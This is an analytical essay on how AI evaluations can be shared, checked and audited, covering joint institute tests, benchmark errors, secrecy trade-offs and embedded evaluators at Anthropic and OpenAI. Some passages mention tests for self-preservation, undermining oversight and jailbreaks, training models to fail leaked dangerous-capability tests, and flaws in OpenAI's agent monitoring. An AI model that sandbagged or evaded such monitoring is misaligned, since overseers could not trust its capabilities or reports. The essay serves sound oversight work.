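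The document's bigger limitation is that it doesn't cover how to build a new test, test safeguards, measure whether a model helps people do harm, or interpret results. Much of the advice also applies to agents, but the members refer readers elsewhere for the difficulties specific to testing them. AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, is outside the document's scope because it is a newly built test of agents. Members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

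### Joint tests with more at stake

The American and British institutes tested unreleased models together in late 2024, after the developers gave both institutes access. They published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The reports covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

These models mattered far more than Llama-3.1 did, but the method was a weaker check on the testers because the two institutes mostly ran different tests on the same model. Running different tests covers more risks, but nobody expects their scores to match, so comparing them would not have exposed an error like Singapore's on the maths test.

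In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. All six models were already public, so neither company got an early look at a new model, but each had somewhat more access than an ordinary customer because the companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings came out, as OpenAI (2025) points out.

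Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, help with misuse, attempts to preserve themselves and the ability to undermine tests and oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mainly because of misuse. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models for jailbreaks, invented facts, deception and whether they follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models.

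Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly good evidence, because a company has little to gain by telling customers that a rival's model is as safe as its own. Its criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is weaker evidence, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI for the same customers. Each company also knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which might have made both more polite than an outsider would have been.

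Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and it's unclear whether they have repeated it. They gave up little by sharing models that were already public. Doing the same before a launch would mean showing an unreleased model to a competitor eager to copy it.

### Has anyone relied on another institute's result?

The most convincing sign of trust would be an institute skipping a test because another had already run it, then acting on the result. The reports on the three exercises record no such case. The exercises could hardly have led to one, because the members warned in the second that nobody should use the results to judge whether a model was fit for release. No government was waiting to make a decision about Llama-3.1 either. The French institute has since suggested that testers with few resources first ask what decision a test will inform.

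Some countries in the joint exercises relied on another country to run the tests. Kenya and Canada have no recorded runs of their own in any exercise, and their language analyses in the second and third exercises depended on answers Singapore had collected. Their staff trusted Singapore to have run the right model with the right settings. But they could read every answer in their languages, which a ministry with only a published score can't do.

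In September 2026, American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 and AISI did not, so Britain could have relied on American testing. The public argument was about restoring AISI's own access. British officials might have been content with an American report if nearly two years of joint testing had built enough trust.

The Network's exercises tested publicly available models on tasks with little at stake. Governments disagree about unreleased models and dangerous skills, and three institutes that agree about a model's ability in school mathematics may still disagree about its ability to carry out a cyberattack. The members also had no reason to distort the results, since nobody loses a sale or a negotiation over a GSM8K score. The exercises therefore can't show how members would behave if a sale or a negotiation depended on the result.

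The usual reply is that institutes must first agree on methods. If a text limit can make three friendly institutes differ by six points on school mathematics, a dispute over a secret hacking test would be hopeless, because nobody could tell a bug from a lie. Open models are the right place to find the bugs because every institute can get the same files. This is a good defence of the first exercise, which traced an unexplained gap to a fault within weeks without requiring the institutes to trust each other.

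The reply is less convincing as a reason to keep to easy tests, because some lessons about method apply only to the models tested. In July 2025 the members found that a limit of 2.5 million tokens was generous. They warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and in 2026 AISI found the same limit too tight for GPT-5.5 on a long hacking task. If institutes put off testing stronger models until they agree on methods, those methods may no longer work.

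The Network could try a harder test on Kimi K3, the open-weight model that AISI and CAISI tested together in 2026. The other eight members could run the same tests on it.

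## What must be shared for others to check a result, and what has to stay secret?

AISI and CAISI would have to share their tasks and the software that runs them before the rest of the International Network could repeat the hacking tests on Kimi K3. Anyone can download the model, so the tests are the sensitive part. A good set of hacking tasks is useful to hackers, and a developer that obtained it could train its next model on the answers. Testers therefore publish some material and withhold the rest, and what they withhold limits which mistakes other people can catch.

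### What outsiders can find with each kind of material

The rows below run from the least revealing material to the most.

| Shared material | Errors an outsider can find with it |
|---|---|
| Summary score | A clash with another tester's score, or a claim that goes well beyond the result |
| Method and settings | A plain harness, a tight token limit, an odd scoring rule, too few runs |
| Result of every task and run | Wrong averages, understated uncertainty, one benchmark that decides the whole result |
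| Full transcripts | Cheating, refusals, broken tools, answers that the grading software misread |
| Tasks and harness | Wrong answer keys, unfair or irrelevant tasks, bugs in the software |
| The model | Almost anything, because the outsider can run the test again |

Outsiders could not have traced the fault in Singapore's maths score, for example, without the transcripts and the code.

A tester can share results for each task without describing the tasks, for example by reporting that a model solved task 17 in 3 of 10 runs. Readers could then recalculate the averages with different weights and work out their own margins of error. They might also notice that every strong model fails the same task, which often means the task is broken.

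Even full transcripts won't show runs that the tester deleted. Chemical laboratories write their study plans in advance. If testers did the same and gave the plan to someone else before starting, outsiders would at least know how many runs to expect.

Access to the model can also be partial. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists several kinds of information that help a tester who doesn't have the full model. A version number, even an arbitrary one, can show whether two testers had the same model and whether customers are getting it. If testers can see the probabilities that a model gives to its possible next words, they can read off a 70% chance of the right answer instead of asking the question many times. Training data can help show whether a result reflects skill or memory. For example, GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn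 in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, impressed people, but the web already had a collection of TikZ animals that the model may have seen in training.

Developers differ widely in what they publish about their tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight of them disclosed about tests of their 2025 models. Anthropic wrote 12 pages on biological risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the test set-up, human baselines and the scores that would rule a danger in or out. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help with chemical or biological weapons, but didn't describe the methods. The institute found nothing published by DeepSeek on dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can still run their own tests on DeepSeek's model, but they can't repeat the ones Anthropic describes.

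### Why testers hold things back

The first reason for secrecy is that test material can be dangerous, since a question about weapons may contain details that an attacker lacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), export-control law may also restrict who can read such questions in another country, and every translator or translation service is another possible leak. The Network's method of translating thousands of prompts would therefore be hard to use for questions about weapons.

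Companies also have trade secrets. Bengio and colleagues argue that countries can share much of what they learn about AI safety with little or no loss of competitive advantage, but they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. A harness that gets better performance from a model than a rival's harness does is one example. Companies can also have less respectable motives for secrecy, and Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may keep its training data private to protect itself from copyright claims.

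Governments worry that leaked results would help rival states. A competitor can learn which line of research is worth trying from a report that a model is unexpectedly good at something. Criminals can also use testers' techniques for drawing out a dangerous skill.

Test questions can leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions in a 100-question test. If 30 of them leak and it memorises the answers, its expected score rises to 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 58. In a test for dangerous skills, a developer could instead train the model to fail the leaked questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and polluted more on the road. An AI developer would hardly need to rely on such clues, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and is running the model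 itself.

These are good reasons to keep questions, some transcripts and model parameters secret, but poor reasons to hide the number of runs or the token limit. They seldom justify hiding numbered task results.

### A proposal for sharing between institutes

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a rule for what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. If something seems useful to share, officials would check whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security, and whether the material contains a company's sensitive information. They would share it if neither applies, withhold it if either does, and decide case by case if they can't tell.

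| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, capability forecasts, test results once a model is on sale |
| Withhold from the Network | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model parameters |

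This is one researcher's proposal and not official policy, though the institutes do already share software and guidance on method.

The list of things to share by default contains no results, which is a problem for a relying party. The list would help a new institute run its own tests, but a ministry deciding whether to believe "we found nothing" needs the detailed methods, which it might not get. It also needs the results before the launch, when the rule would withhold them. Thurnherr leaves room for the two institutes to share more with particular allies, and expects the rule to become outdated quickly. For instance, if Britain could compel companies to hand over information, it would have less reason to fear upsetting them.

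Thurnherr also warns that sharing too much could produce a research "monoculture". If every institute uses the same test, its mistakes will affect all of their results.

### How many test questions are wrong?

There can be many such mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks on which CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with American models, is a public set of 500 programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked those 138 because models often failed them, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the 500.

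FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, is mostly secret. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, and after a second review of a random sample Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

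Chance is unlikely to explain why reviewers found so few errors in the first sample. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem only about 3 times in 10,000. The first reviewers probably missed many faults, though Epoch may also have counted errors more strictly the second time.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models kept similar rankings after the correction, but their scores rose across the board. The old version was therefore still a reasonable guide to which model was better, but it understated how good each model was, which is what safety thresholds depend on. Suppose 42% of the questions in a secret biology test had wrong answer keys. A model that answered every question correctly would score 58%, and would not reach a government's safety threshold of 60%.

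Secrecy can't have helped, since so few people could read the problems, but SWE-bench Verified was public and had plenty of faults too. Publication makes checking possible, but somebody still has to spend the hours on it. Its drawback is that models may see the problems in training, and OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of those in SWE-bench.

### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems?

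OpenAI was one of the few organisations that could read the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, because it had paid for it. Most people didn't know this when Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email about the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, and a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support.

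In January 2025 a critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many contributors had never heard of the connection. The press soon took up the story, for example Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu as admitting that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

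- OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set.
- The holdout set would have 50 problems, and OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
- Epoch had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor.

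Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. A contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Other commenters pointed out that the promise might not stop OpenAI from running the test on many unfinished models and keeping whatever changes raised the score, since this wouldn't involve training on the problems. A rival that got one score from Epoch for each finished model couldn't do that.

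The holdout set was the best answer to these doubts, but it wasn't ready. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician said they were still developing it. The mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

A test on the 50 holdout problems could have revealed a large advantage from having seen the other problems, but could easily have missed a moderate one. Suppose o3 solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had seen. If it solved 5 of the 50 holdout problems, the exact 95% interval would be 3% to 22%, a fair sign that something was wrong. If it solved 9, the interval would be 9% to 31%, which includes 25%. OpenAI also had the questions and could have paid its own mathematicians to solve them.

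A later pair of scores was just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the FrontierMath problems. The same model scored 11% in Epoch's own harness, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Better elicitation could explain the gap, and so could training or tuning on the problems. The two scores alone weren't enough to tell which, but Epoch could have made progress by running the model with OpenAI's settings on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

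OpenAI's exclusive access didn't give it a permanent lead. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top scores on the corrected FrontierMath problems, with 87% on the easier set and 88% on the hardest. Those scores are little evidence of whether OpenAI had an advantage in 2024. Epoch has since become more open about its sponsors. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discloses near the top that Google commissioned the work and that Epoch kept editorial control. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

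### Showing part of a test

A tester can help outsiders judge a secret test by releasing a few of its questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) asks for one example question from each benchmark, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus. One question shows what the test looks like but reveals very little about the test's quality, especially if the tester chooses the question.

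A dozen questions would be much better evidence if somebody else drew them at random. If 42% of questions are faulty, a random dozen would include at least one faulty question 99.9% of the time, compared with about 46% of the time if 5% are faulty. Epoch has published 12 FrontierMath problems, along with records of models' attempts at them. But only experts can spot a fault, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

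The Forum's guidelines would limit detailed methods and analysis to trusted researchers, agencies and other developers. Private test sets and specific weaknesses would go to even fewer people, although a tester might publish a weakness after the developer had fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Forum members couldn't agree on whether to publish elicitation methods. They suggested publishing the hours spent on elicitation instead, which would at least show whether the tester had made an effort.

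Some of the Forum's experts wanted more openness whenever a developer claims that its model can't do something dangerous. This is sensible, because that is the easiest result to get by not testing hard, and a transcript of a model failing to design a virus is usually safer to publish than one of it succeeding. However, publishing the test questions is equally dangerous whether the model fails or succeeds.

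Outsiders could read the more dangerous transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. Kenyan and Canadian staff have already done something similar with harmless material, reading answers that Singapore had collected in the Network's joint exercises. In a serious dispute, the outside readers should choose which runs to read and be free to publish their verdict. The freedom to publish matters because a company may otherwise be able to block findings, as OpenAI legally could have done with some of METR's conclusions under their agreement.

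In a few fields, testers don't need secret answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a public set of 68 mathematical statements that nobody had proved or disproved when Epoch assembled it in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and a program checks its proof line by line. A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist when it was trained. By 29 October, however, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, and later models may train on those solutions. Few dangerous skills can be tested this way. A working attack on real software can also be checked without a secret answer, but publishing it would help other attackers.

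### Keeping secrets from both sides

When an evaluator tests a closed model, the evaluator and the model's owner each have secrets that the other would like to see. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem if each party needs some of the information that the other wants to keep private.

The first overlap is training data and the model's inner workings, which evaluators want to see and developers want to hide. The second is the evaluator's questions. A developer doesn't need them, but it wants to be sure that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits and isn't trying to steal the model. The simplest way to be sure is to read everything the evaluator sends, including the questions.

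Most outside tests run on the developer's own computers, so the developer could read them. Some companies offer customers a service that keeps no records, but Bucknall and colleagues say it's unclear whether evaluators get this service or could verify that no records are kept. Because of this risk, the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on its "semi-private" puzzles and kept a fully private set away from the company. Evaluators have little power to demand better terms because the developer can refuse to take part.

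The paper's least technical remedy is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what that side needs to know. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control. Cryptography or secure hardware might eventually serve the same purpose.

One objection to hiding tests from developers is that it makes the tests worse, because developers know their models best. After an early test by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than show developers the test, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows. That seems right for secret questions but less so for the harness, because a developer can explain how to get the best out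 of its model without seeing the questions.

### What developers tell each other

Developers share some safety findings among themselves. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Frontier Model Forum, 2025). *Progress Update* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols under legal arrangements that protect their intellectual property and keep them within competition law. It doesn't specify how much they have shared or what anyone changed as a result.

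The agreement helps companies fix weaknesses that several models share. It helps much less with checking results, because it doesn't require a company to let a rival examine the tests behind its safety claims. It also leaves out many developers, including xAI and every Chinese company. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a subcommittee hearing that the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, though the Forum plans to try sharing with some non-members.

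Governments can get information from developers in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes voluntary and sometimes informal briefings, in which a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or early findings from simulated attacks. An agency could learn of a danger from such a briefing months before the public does, but it would hear only what the developer chose to tell it.

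## Can independent auditors stand in for parties that cannot test?

An outside auditor working inside a developer might find things the company would leave out of a briefing, and could report them to everyone who can't run tests. Governments already depend on private auditors for company accounts, food safety and factory emissions. But the audited company usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time, so auditors have a reason to be lenient.

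### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how much this matters comes from factory audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

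The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class themselves, made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants.
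4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

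| Plants | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the colleges reported 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at their plants under the new system. Better incentives therefore changed what auditors did, without the need to find more honest ones.

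Plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the effect on air was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the difference, because part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had good reason to, since the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

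Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also think some of the changes would probably fail alone. For example, a central fund would do little if the plant could still choose a lenient auditor.

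### What evaluators asked for

An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. In September 2026 Anthropic committed itself to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Days later more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a letter setting out what this should mean, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

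1. Developers don't own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and don't make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. Each developer admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company can redact only for a short list of reasons, such as security and intellectual property, and within a time limit.
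4. Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding continues if their findings are unflattering.
5. They get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the company's own senior risk assessors, and can talk to staff one to one.

The letter cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to write down such conditions. Early adopters of the standard include METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. With a common standard, an evaluator doesn't have to negotiate every clause from scratch with a company that can walk away, and readers can ask whether a particular evaluation met it.

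People from METR and Transluce signed the letter, so it is partly a list of what evaluators want for themselves. The conditions are sensible, but unlike the Gujarat experiment, they let the developer choose its evaluators and don't require anyone to recheck a sample of their work. They also let the developer pay the evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Gujarat's old system shows the weakness of that rule, because an auditor on a fixed fee can still hope that a favorable report will bring next year's contract.

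### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the arrangement described in the letter. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

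METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review on those terms is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, so a relying party would want to know how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

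OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the evaluators' tasks, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they talk to |
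| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts | One training run, although METR had proposed a much broader survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

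This is much less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks staff are especially useful for pointing out what outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

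Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) These reasons are sometimes legitimate, but "technical difficulty" is broad enough to cover almost any information a company would prefer not to retrieve.

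Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo has the right to say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that there was something to disclose.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had no such right in a pilot at OpenAI from July to August. Each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI staff accompanied on site. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose where it had. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected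 its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has verified this.

As thezvi points out, none of the four new assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. The gap in the assessments is therefore odd, because someone has to check whether companies keep to their frameworks.

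### The AI agreements next to the Gujarat experiment

| Feature | Gujarat, new system | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The developer chooses |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | Donors fund METR; arrangements for the others are less clear |
| Rechecks | Unannounced, for 20% of readings | None announced |
| Full report | Goes to the regulator | Goes to the developer, which can redact the public version |

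METR has a better payment arrangement than the old Gujarat auditors had. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee for its work, though developers give it access and free tokens. But access matters more to METR than a fee would, because an evaluator can't do this kind of work without it. The fear of losing access could therefore soften a report just as the fear of losing a client could.

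METR's record suggests that it hasn't held back criticism. When it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates AI research, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other objections, METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's staff survey was small and poorly framed, and so provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic still gave METR the highest tier of access. The case reflects well on both, but it doesn't show how many evaluators held back, or how many were never invited because a developer expected trouble from them.

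Older professions haven't solved the problem either. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the American securities regulator recommended forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Evidence from credit ratings also suggests that who pays matters. An agency paid by the companies it rated and an agency paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same company when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

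Assigning AI evaluators at random would be harder than assigning pollution auditors, because there are so few. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for the experiment's plants in the first year, and more volunteered than the researchers needed. In AI, a single evaluator, METR, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, took part in the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, studied the pace of research at Anthropic, has staff embedded there, and is about to examine OpenAI's largest training run. If METR has a blind spot, it could affect all five pieces of work. A random draw from only four or five evaluators would also be fairly predictable.

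Developers also object to a lottery because they worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival, and choosing the evaluator is one way to manage that risk. As a workable compromise, developers could object in advance to particular people on security grounds, and someone else could draw the evaluators at random from those who remain. Rechecks need fewer people than full audits. In Gujarat, the colleges rechecked only one reading in five, and a government institute such as AISI could similarly repeat a few of the embedded evaluators' experiments with the same access. Each recheck would need enough runs to distinguish an error from random variation.

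### When access isn't evidence

METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, shows that an outsider can learn a lot inside a developer, though little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data, had results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff, under an arrangement separate from that of the embedded evaluators. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research, but this estimate is very uncertain.

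Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for these conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

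McCandlish's reason is serious, but a company that wanted to hide a weak argument could give the same one. Readers of the public version know that METR saw a lot and what it concluded, but they can't follow the steps in between. Saying that an evaluator had "unprecedented access" can make a finding sound better supported than it is. A ministry that reads only the headline figure won't know that METR's staff disagreed about parts of the data.

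Still, the public got an independent assessment that Anthropic alone couldn't have provided. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had given them little thought, and because a faster individual doesn't mean an equally faster company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and could have presented the estimate more favorably.

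Auditors also need enough time to use their access. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that, because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing this, since readers would have had a very different impression if the report had mentioned only full access to the records.

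In Gujarat, the regulator received the complete audit report, regardless of what the public saw. A similar arrangement could partly solve the problem of redactions in AI evaluations. An evaluator could send its full report to a few governments under a confidentiality agreement, which would let a company protect its secrets from competitors without asking everybody to trust one small nonprofit. Developers would object that governments leak, and American developers might not want to show such a report to a foreign government.

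### What the rules require

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, but it didn't mention Altman's more demanding promise. If an auditor finds that a company has broken the accord, nobody can fine the company, though the embarrassment might have some effect.

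Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, on top of their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is understandable when there are so few evaluators, but it means a company benefits from finding nobody suitable. The code also lets the company choose its evaluator.

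Neither text tells a relying party how thorough a particular audit was. The proposed AI Assurance Levels would grade this from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are nearer the bottom of this scale than the top, and METR's position at Anthropic is somewhat higher. A ministry in Nairobi could use a grade more easily than it could compare half a dozen contracts, but someone independent would have to award it.

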